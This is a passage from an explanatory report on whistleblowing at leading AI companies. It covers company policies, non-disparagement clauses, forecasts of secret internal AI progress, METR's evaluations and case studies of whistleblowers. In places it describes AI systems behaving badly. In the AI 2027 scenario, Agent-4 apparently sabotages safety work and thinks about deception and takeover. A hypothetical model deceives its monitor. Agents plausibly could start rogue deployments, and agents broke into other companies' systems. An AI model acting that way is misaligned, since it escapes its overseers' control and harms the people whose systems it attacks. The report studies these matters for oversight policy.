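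AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that a whistleblowing policy contains procedures and guarantees rather than algorithms, so companies can publish it without revealing secrets to competitors. Companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. AIWI asks AI companies to also report how many concerns they receive, how they handle them and whether the people who raise them face retaliation. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

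Its interviews with AI employees suggest that secrecy also causes problems inside the companies. Many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, though not dismissal. People who contact a whistleblower group may be less satisfied than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common such fears are.

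AIWI founder Karl Koch told Transformer that one company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he declined to name it. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

In December 2025 Anthropic published the part of its policy that covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for the rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment, the first by a leading AI company, to monitor the system through internal and external reviews. But both recipients are senior managers, and an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak has no breach to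 report under this policy. Anthropic posted an updated version in March 2026.

When Anthropic published its policy, the number of companies without a public one fell from five of the six to four. Those four were Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, and this is still AIWI's latest full count. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) again listed the first three as unpublished. None of the four is known to have published a full policy since.

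### OpenAI's policy compared with the letter

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on 12 January 2026 with a much longer one, which AIWI considers the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judges that the new policy wholly or partly addresses eight. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

The largest change is a separate category for AI safety concerns. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern of this kind. The category is close to what Saunders meant by a risk-related concern.

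OpenAI's process for safety concerns is nevertheless weaker than its process for misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI gathers documents, interviews the people involved and aims to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The researcher with the six-page memo might therefore be told that the right executives had considered the matter, even though no one had checked whether their decision was correct.

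OpenAI's policy meets parts of the letter's second principle. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI states that it cannot obtain the metadata that would identify them, but the policy gives them no way to check this. They may also go to any outside authority, including Congress or California's attorney general, without telling the company first. But Compliance decides whether a concern reported internally reaches the board, and the policy provides no independent organisation with technical expertise to receive reports. The signatories also wanted former employees included, but the policy mentions them only in an appendix for the European Union.

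OpenAI has not adopted the parts of the third and fourth principles that concern the public. Its policy lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Only the European appendix discusses going public, which it says EU law may protect if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The exception for imminent danger is more generous than the letter's fourth principle, which does not cover an employee who has no time to wait for an answer.

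A company's policy also gives employees less security than a law would. AIWI warns that such promises usually create no enforceable rights unless the company expressly says so, and that standard American employment contracts let employers dismiss people at will. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) then argued that the company's actions kept contradicting its words.

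### Google's lifetime ban on criticism

Even the letter's first and least demanding principle was still in dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the military use of Google's technology. She criticised the company publicly despite having signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Her colleagues in Britain then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them.

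A Google executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), summarising a report in The Washington Post, adds that Google has removed the ban on criticism after employment from new staff contracts. Google also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. Employees want it to change existing contracts too. One told the Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

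The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce such agreements. Google's assurance to former staff meets the request not to enforce them for as long as the company keeps its word, but the old contracts still contain a lifetime ban.

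## Why short-timeline forecasters rely on insiders for warning

The right-to-warn letter argued for relying on employees because governments could not yet oversee AI companies. People with short timelines have another reason to rely on insiders. If AI systems soon do much of the work of building their successors, a company could go from a useful system to a dangerous one within months and release neither, so anyone waiting to test a public version would find out too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter and now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has developed this argument in several works since 2024.

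### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on insiders depends on five claims:

1. Companies use their strongest AI systems internally before they release them.
2. During that time, people outside see only older systems.
3. Some employees see the danger and understand it.
4. Those employees would speak if it cost them less.
5. Their warning reaches someone who can act on it in time.

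A useful warning depends on all of these claims holding, so doubts about them compound. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding when a dangerous system appeared, a useful warning would arrive only about a third of the time. That could still justify a law that imposes little burden, but it would be a poor reason to neglect other sources of warning.

The claims that employees would speak and that someone would listen depend on how people and institutions behave under pressure. The other three claims are about who knows what, and by late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on them.

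### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work. From January 2027 the company keeps its best models for its own research. The only people who know the models' full capabilities are the team working on them, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. In May, a defence contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but it hears nothing because OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment.

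By September the newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. An older model that monitors it finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. The safety researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand it. The company's leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

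AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about Agent-4, OpenBrain's secret AI, to The New York Times in October. The public first hears of Agent-4 under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also describes tests in which Agent-4 showed extreme ability to help with bioweapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs. The backlash is massive, and Chinese and Russian propaganda makes it worse. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Allied governments realise that they have seen only obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

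The White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Officials then announce that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established oversight.

The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, arguing that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead over China. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed. The story stops before anyone has decided, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, one in which OpenBrain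 slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. But the scene only illustrates the argument and isn't evidence for it, because the team chose to have someone leak the memo, a newspaper print it and Congress respond within the month. In reality, an employee might keep quiet, or Congress might be busy with something else.

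The scene is more informative about what the forecasters expect from a leak. Both endings follow from the same leak, which brings more government officials into the decision, but the group is still small and its members still disagree about the evidence.

### What Kokotajlo and Dean Ball agreed on

People can support whistleblower protection without believing the dates in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for TIME with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. The article appeared on 15 October 2024, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Kokotajlo and Ball still disagreed about the bill.

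They shared a deep uncertainty about where AI was going. Some forecasters thought it would matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected AGI. The leading companies rarely published their most advanced research, so the public had little basis for judging who was right. Kokotajlo and Ball thought it conceivable that a company could build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret, with only its own staff and perhaps some senior officials aware of it. They proposed four measures, any of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

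- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, though not how it had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, meaning its explanations of why its models will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve them.
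- Employees who reported violations of law or extreme risks would have protection. The two writers considered the final wording of SB 1047 "reasonably close to the ideal" on this point and suggested starting from it.

Most of Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal consists of companies informing the public directly. They wanted whistleblowers to hold the companies to the law and to their own commitments, a more modest job than raising the first alarm about a secret system. For example, an employee could report that a published safety case left out the worst test result. Whistleblower protection also makes sense if timelines are long. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, employees will have few extreme risks to report and the protection will place little burden on companies.

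### How far ahead the internal systems are

By 2026 there was direct evidence that companies use models they have not released. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the AI evaluator METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The claim that companies use their strongest systems internally first therefore accurately describes current practice.

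How long the public has to wait for those systems is less certain. In AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it exists. He predicted that they would wait longer as they approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. But competition also gives companies a reason to release models early. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a model once its rivals have matched the previous one. Kokotajlo also accepted that secrecy might be impossible if AGI had to learn from millions of customers, though he did not expect this.

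The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier figure of seven months for 2019 to 2024. Suppose an internal model is nine months ahead of the public one and both follow the trend. The internal model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long if the doubling time is seven months, and nearly six times as long if it is 3.6 months. At the faster rate, even a three-month lead means tasks about 1.8 times as long.

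This calculation depends on Kokotajlo's guess about the lead, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. A model that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain.

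Outsiders who saw only public models could also miss a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models over time. From the public models alone, one could argue that capabilities had jumped once and otherwise kept improving at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. The chart included them because Anthropic had let METR see and publish their scores.

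### What METR found at Anthropic

The chart came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the best evidence so far on what outsiders miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, conducted about 15 staff interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

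Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to say whether the removals mattered. METR said they did, writing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future progress.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who fears a race between companies, because a rival could use such figures to decide which research to pursue. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check most of the best evidence.

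The public had also been missing details from Anthropic's risk report since August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, though not yet a doubling. The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

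The difference matters because a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

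An employee who had read both versions in August could have pointed out the difference immediately. The public learned of it in November, after most of a doubling time had passed, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in. This supports the claim that outsiders are behind, since they did not know about the company's doubts or have its newest models. It would still have been an awkward case for a whistleblower, because the public statement matched the company's central estimate and METR considered the risk low.

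Mowshowitz questions how much of this was hidden. People inside the companies had been saying publicly for some time that progress was fast and timelines were short, and he was surprised that METR's result surprised so many readers. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Many well-informed outsiders had nevertheless expected less. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. These outsiders had heard the warnings but were not convinced, perhaps because AI companies also benefit from impressive claims about their products. If so, one more employee saying that things are moving fast would change few minds, but an employee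 who had a document, or could tell an evaluator which document to ask for, might change more.

### Whether employees would know and understand

Kokotajlo's own forecasts cast doubt on the claim that some employees will see the danger and understand it. In his essay for AI Futures, he expects companies to divide their staff into silos, so that only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people would check whether those systems were trustworthy. He also notes that AGI would let a company do its research with fewer people than it took to run earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. A smaller project has fewer people who might object to it, and its leaks are easier to trace.

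Silos can also split a danger into pieces that look harmless separately. Suppose one team finds that a model can sometimes deceive the program that monitors it, and another team, unaware of this, gives the same model control of the company's network security. Neither team has much to report because neither sees the combined danger. The safety researchers in *AI 2027* avoid this problem because they can collect the test results and know how much of the company's work Agent-4 controls. A company with stricter silos might have no one who knows both.

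Companies still have good reasons for silos. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal a model with the help of an insider's legitimate access, and a spy on the staff keeps passing research secrets to Beijing for months. Letting every researcher see every result helps spies as well as potential whistleblowers. One compromise would be to restrict access to the methods, which a thief would want, and let many more employees see test results and safety memos. Kokotajlo's essay makes a similar recommendation, that companies publish their safety cases and encourage employees to comment on them publicly, including critically, without prior approval.

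Automation affects what employees know as well as how many of them there are. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. By September they can barely follow what the AI systems are doing and depend on an older AI to notice that something is wrong. If that model had missed the signs or not reported them, there would have been no memo for a whistleblower to leak.

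Companies had not reached that stage by autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". People were still doing essential work and could see what was happening around them. If Kokotajlo is right about the trend, employees are better placed to warn the public now than they will be when the systems are most dangerous. This is a reason to pass whistleblower laws early, and not to expect them to work as well later. No one has published data on how many people at a leading company know what its best internal model can do, so Kokotajlo's figure of a few dozen remains a forecast.

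Employees may also see the evidence without knowing what it means. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. Previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

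A real warning is therefore likely to resemble the memo in *AI 2027*, with several worrying signs but no proof. A weaker version of the claim about employees' knowledge still holds. Some employees will probably have good reason to worry before outsiders do, but they will often disagree about how much. A law that required certainty would exclude most useful warnings.

### Warnings that don't depend on a whistleblower

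Some of the most specific warnings about internal models in 2026 came from METR, with the companies' cooperation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion of its study of four companies, which was that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing. An employee of one company could hardly have reached that conclusion about all four. Evaluators can also compare companies, publish under their own names and keep their jobs.

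The arrangement depends on the companies' consent, however. Midway through METR's visit in autumn 2026, Anthropic dropped one planned check, on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with that concern has a milder version of the employee's problem. Employees could help even without speaking publicly, because they may know what the company chose not to show.

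Required disclosure would remove the need for consent, but the United States had little of it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) explained that no broad federal rule obliges a company to report dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that finds something alarming in a test, with no breach and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public, and this is when employees' warnings are most valuable.

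Once a dangerous system causes harm outside the company, the victims can report it themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Merken and Scarcella. A company in Hugging Face's position can investigate a break-in and announce it without asking the AI developer, even if it doesn't know an AI was responsible. It has no confidentiality agreement with the developer and no shares that the developer's managers could cancel. Any developer whose system breaks into another company therefore has to assume the news may come out anyway, which is a good reason to disclose it promptly.

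By mid-September, outside researchers had identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. METR also published a short independent investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved. The public learned a good deal from these accounts about what had gone wrong, and no employee had to break a confidentiality agreement to provide them.

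Victims reported the break-ins only after they happened, which could warn others but was too late to prevent the harm to themselves. Some dangers also have no victim who would notice in time. Nobody outside Anthropic suffered a visible injury when its research sped up, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 does nothing dramatic that an outsider could detect. For such dangers, the realistic sources of early warning are the company, any evaluator it has let in, and its employees. The forecasters are right that, of these three, only employees can speak when the company wants silence. They have a weaker case for treating employees as the main source in general, since evaluators and victims supplied so much of what the public learned in 2026.

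### From protected insiders to open research

Kokotajlo once opposed openness in AGI development because, as he explains in the AI Futures essay, he thought it would intensify the race between developers and the least careful would win. By 2025 he had concluded that the race was happening anyway. He also expected China's government to learn about American progress even if the American public did not, much as the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

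He had also come to expect less from whistleblowers in the most dangerous period. If a company confided in the president early, he argued, the president's first thought about a whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help suppress or discredit the warning. He proposed making secrecy difficult by having companies publish their best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies were using internally. He still wanted to keep the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists.

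*AI 2040* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, goes much further. Its central proposal, Plan A, is an agreement in which the United States and China each verify that the other is developing AI safely. The forecasters compared several ways to do this and recommended what they call total research transparency, the most open option that still allows companies to train new models. Almost all code, algorithms and experiments would become public more or less immediately, while the weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and study the newest models with the same access as a company's own researchers.

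The main drawback is that other developers could copy the algorithms, including any that run secret projects in breach of the agreement. The forecasters estimate very roughly that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, against 14 per cent if researchers had to live and work inside a sealed site. They accept this risk because they worry more about bad decisions by governments and companies than about secret projects. They also think it is extremely difficult to keep algorithms from a determined state. Companies would lose most of their trade secrets, which are their main advantage over competitors. The forecasters see this as a benefit because it would reduce the incentive to race, but the companies would probably fight it.

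Under such a system the public would rely much less on insiders. Thousands of outsiders could find the signs that the safety team found in *AI 2027* and publish them without risking their jobs. The forecasters also want this because they think AI company staff have too large a conflict of interest for governments to trust them for unbiased advice on regulation. That seems to conflict with their earlier reliance on employees, but the two positions are compatible if the bias mostly runs in one direction. An employee with valuable shares has a motive to say that everything is fine, so her reassurance is weak evidence, but a warning that could cost her those shares deserves more attention.

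Plan A would need an agreement between two governments that distrust each other, and nothing like it exists. *AI 2040* also describes a less ambitious option, in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside the data centres and the public would learn about the research there mainly from redacted versions of the auditors' reports. An auditor who thought a redaction hid something dangerous would face much the same choice as an AI company employee does now, and would need similar protection.

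## What makes insiders speak, and whether they are heard

The forecasters' argument also depends on the assumptions that employees would speak up if they had less to lose, and that their warning would reach someone able to act on it in time. Few people have raised an alarm from inside an AI company, so most of the evidence on both points comes from other industries.

### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what makes people report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled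 in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and how it came out.

They left fields blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. They counted every unknown case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper one.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
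| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43 to 83% |
| Faced social pressure not to report | 47 to 77% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40 to 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57 to 67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43 to 57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for moral motives may be too high, because whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered.

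The deterrents matter more for AI policy. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were about equally common, and a law against retaliation directly addresses only the first. An employee who expects officials to ignore her has little reason to speak even if speaking is safe. The law also may not repair the harm retaliation causes. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story in 2026.

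The timing in the 30 cases is only partly encouraging. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half first reported it inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported it outside. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. Even one year is a long time in AI, because at the doubling time METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in twelve months.

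Everyone in the sample spoke, and became well known for it. The figures therefore cannot show what would have persuaded the people who kept quiet, who may have been more afraid, less sure of the facts or less troubled. Beri and Baker gathered some information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to release. The sample also cannot show how often whistleblowing works, because a report that everyone ignores rarely makes a list of notable cases. More insiders would plausibly speak if the personal consequences were milder, but most of these 30 people spoke despite serious ones.

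### The warning about the Titan submersible

David Lochridge, one of the 30, was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which was building a carbon-fibre submersible to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he gave his managers an inspection report warning that nobody had properly scanned the hull for flaws and that the viewport's maker had not rated it for the depth of the wreck. OceanGate dismissed him within days.

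In February he complained to OSHA, which passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. That summer OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken his confidentiality agreement, and he countersued. They settled in November, and he dropped his complaint. On 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded on a dive, killing all five people aboard. The Coast Guard then held a full investigation. Its August 2025 report listed an ineffective whistleblower process among the contributing factors, along with weak rules for vessels of novel design.

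Lochridge understood the danger, and his warning reached two government agencies more than five years before the disaster. Lower costs might have kept him from settling, but the main failure came after the agencies had received his warning. Like advanced AI models, the submersible was an unusual design that existing rules hardly covered.

Officials can move much faster. In August 2025 the press obtained a 200-page internal document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The document was in plain English, and almost anyone could see what was wrong with it. An attorney general would find it much harder to interpret a test result suggesting that a model deceives its monitors.

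### Rewards

Beri and Baker draw ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any sanction that results.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
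5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect the office's computers against anyone trying to identify whistleblowers.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

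The first two follow the model of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. If a company pays a $20 million penalty in full, the person who reported the offence receives $2 million to $6 million. The money comes from a fund financed by securities offenders.

The SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2025 and turned down 275 others, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The average payment was about $1.25 million, less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. One person whose information had substantially advanced an investigation received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money when it made the award. Total payments also vary widely from year to year.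 They were $255 million a year earlier, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

Few of the 30 whistleblowers had a financial motive, but only four used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. Evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives is mixed. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than 30 per cent of the sanction, since they may give up unusually lucrative careers, but that the reward should always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise an employee and her employer could profit by agreeing to break the law, paying the fine and sharing the reward.

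These rewards work poorly when the dangerous conduct is legal. The engineer in San Francisco whose model could plan an attack on a power grid had no violation to report, so there would be no fine from which to pay her 30 per cent. Making her employer's conduct illegal would solve only part of the problem, because the most valuable warning leads a company to fix a fault before it does damage, which may leave regulators with little to punish. The SEC also pays only at the end of a case, which could be years after she lost her salary.

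A legislature could instead create a public fund to pay for useful warnings, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Officials would then have to put a price on a disaster that never happened, and employees would have a reason to exaggerate. Rewarding employees with a percentage of the fine makes more sense when a company has lied about safety, because a regulator can prove the lie and fine the company.

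### Six people who saw the result

Anonymity could make speaking out less risky without anyone paying a reward. It works best when many people had access to the same information. If six people saw a test result and a newspaper prints it, their manager has six suspects. Every further detail can shorten the list. If the article also repeats a remark from a meeting that only three of the six attended, three suspects remain. If one of those three raised the same concern with the manager a month earlier, that person is the obvious suspect. Raising a concern inside the company first can therefore make it harder to stay anonymous later, and many people start that way. According to AIWI, all six of the named AI and technology whistleblowers it profiles did.

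Software makes it easier to search for the source of a leak. OpenAI's security staff reportedly feed news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information, the system looks for files and channels containing the published facts and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company also has a legitimate use for such a tool, since it has to find people who sell its secrets.

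A whistleblower could leave out details that could identify her, but those details are often what makes her credible. A statement as vague as "Some people at the company are worried" protects her identity but convinces nobody. Anonymity can also weaken her legal position. If the company guesses who she is and gives her a bad review, she may struggle to prove that it knew about her report. Beri and Baker point out that some whistleblowers may go public because this makes any retaliation easier to see.

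Only four of their 30 cases involved a whistleblower who asked for anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. The low number probably reflects the sample, because an unnamed source is less likely to become famous. In AI, insiders who disclose now usually do so anonymously. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists without giving their names.

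Anonymous reporting would be safer if more people saw the test results, which Kokotajlo recommends for other reasons. An outside reviewer who interviews all six members of the team can also provide some cover, because the manager cannot tell which of them mentioned the result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior management. But it also lists self-censorship among the obstacles to such reviews. An employee who expects her manager to see the reviewer's notes may say as little to the reviewer as to anyone else.

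### What AI employees know about their options

AIWI has surveyed employees of the leading AI companies, and its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Of those whose employer claimed to have an internal whistleblowing policy, 55 per cent did not know it existed.

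Koch gave no sample size, and AIWI sent many of the survey links through its own network, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. As with AIWI's interviews, dissatisfied employees may have been more willing to answer. But the survey probably overstates how many employees have heard of a support group, since people in contact with AIWI should be more likely than their colleagues to know of one. AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University and plans to publish it. To screen out impostors, the new survey includes questions that only someone working at these companies should be able to answer.

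A small preliminary study also points to social pressure. It found that engineers recognise the risks of their work but their workplace culture stops them from acting, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*. The researchers plan to test this on a larger group.

Early legal advice can change the outcome of a case. Koch described a Google employee who complained internally about research misconduct and lost their job. One of the employee's emails happened to use the word "fraud", which helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law, and Google eventually settled. Koch also said the SEC has refused rewards to people who published their information before reporting it to the agency, because it was then no longer new.

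The Signals Network, Psst and the Government Accountability Project can arrange free lawyers, counselling and guidance. AIWI's service, Third Opinion, is for employees who don't yet know whether they have anything to report. An employee sends a question through the anonymous Tor browser, and AIWI finds an independent expert who can answer it without learning where she works or seeing confidential material. The expert can tell her how worrying a certain kind of test result would usually be, but cannot judge her company's result without seeing it.

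Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, had no such help when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. After consulting friends, he took his concerns to the board, and OpenAI removed him from the project. He expects only a few dozen people will ever seriously consider raising an alarm of this kind, and Koch thinks a few thousand worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. With so few potential whistleblowers, a modest amount of advice could reach most of them, but it would also matter if fear or confusion kept even one or two silent.

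### Speaking together

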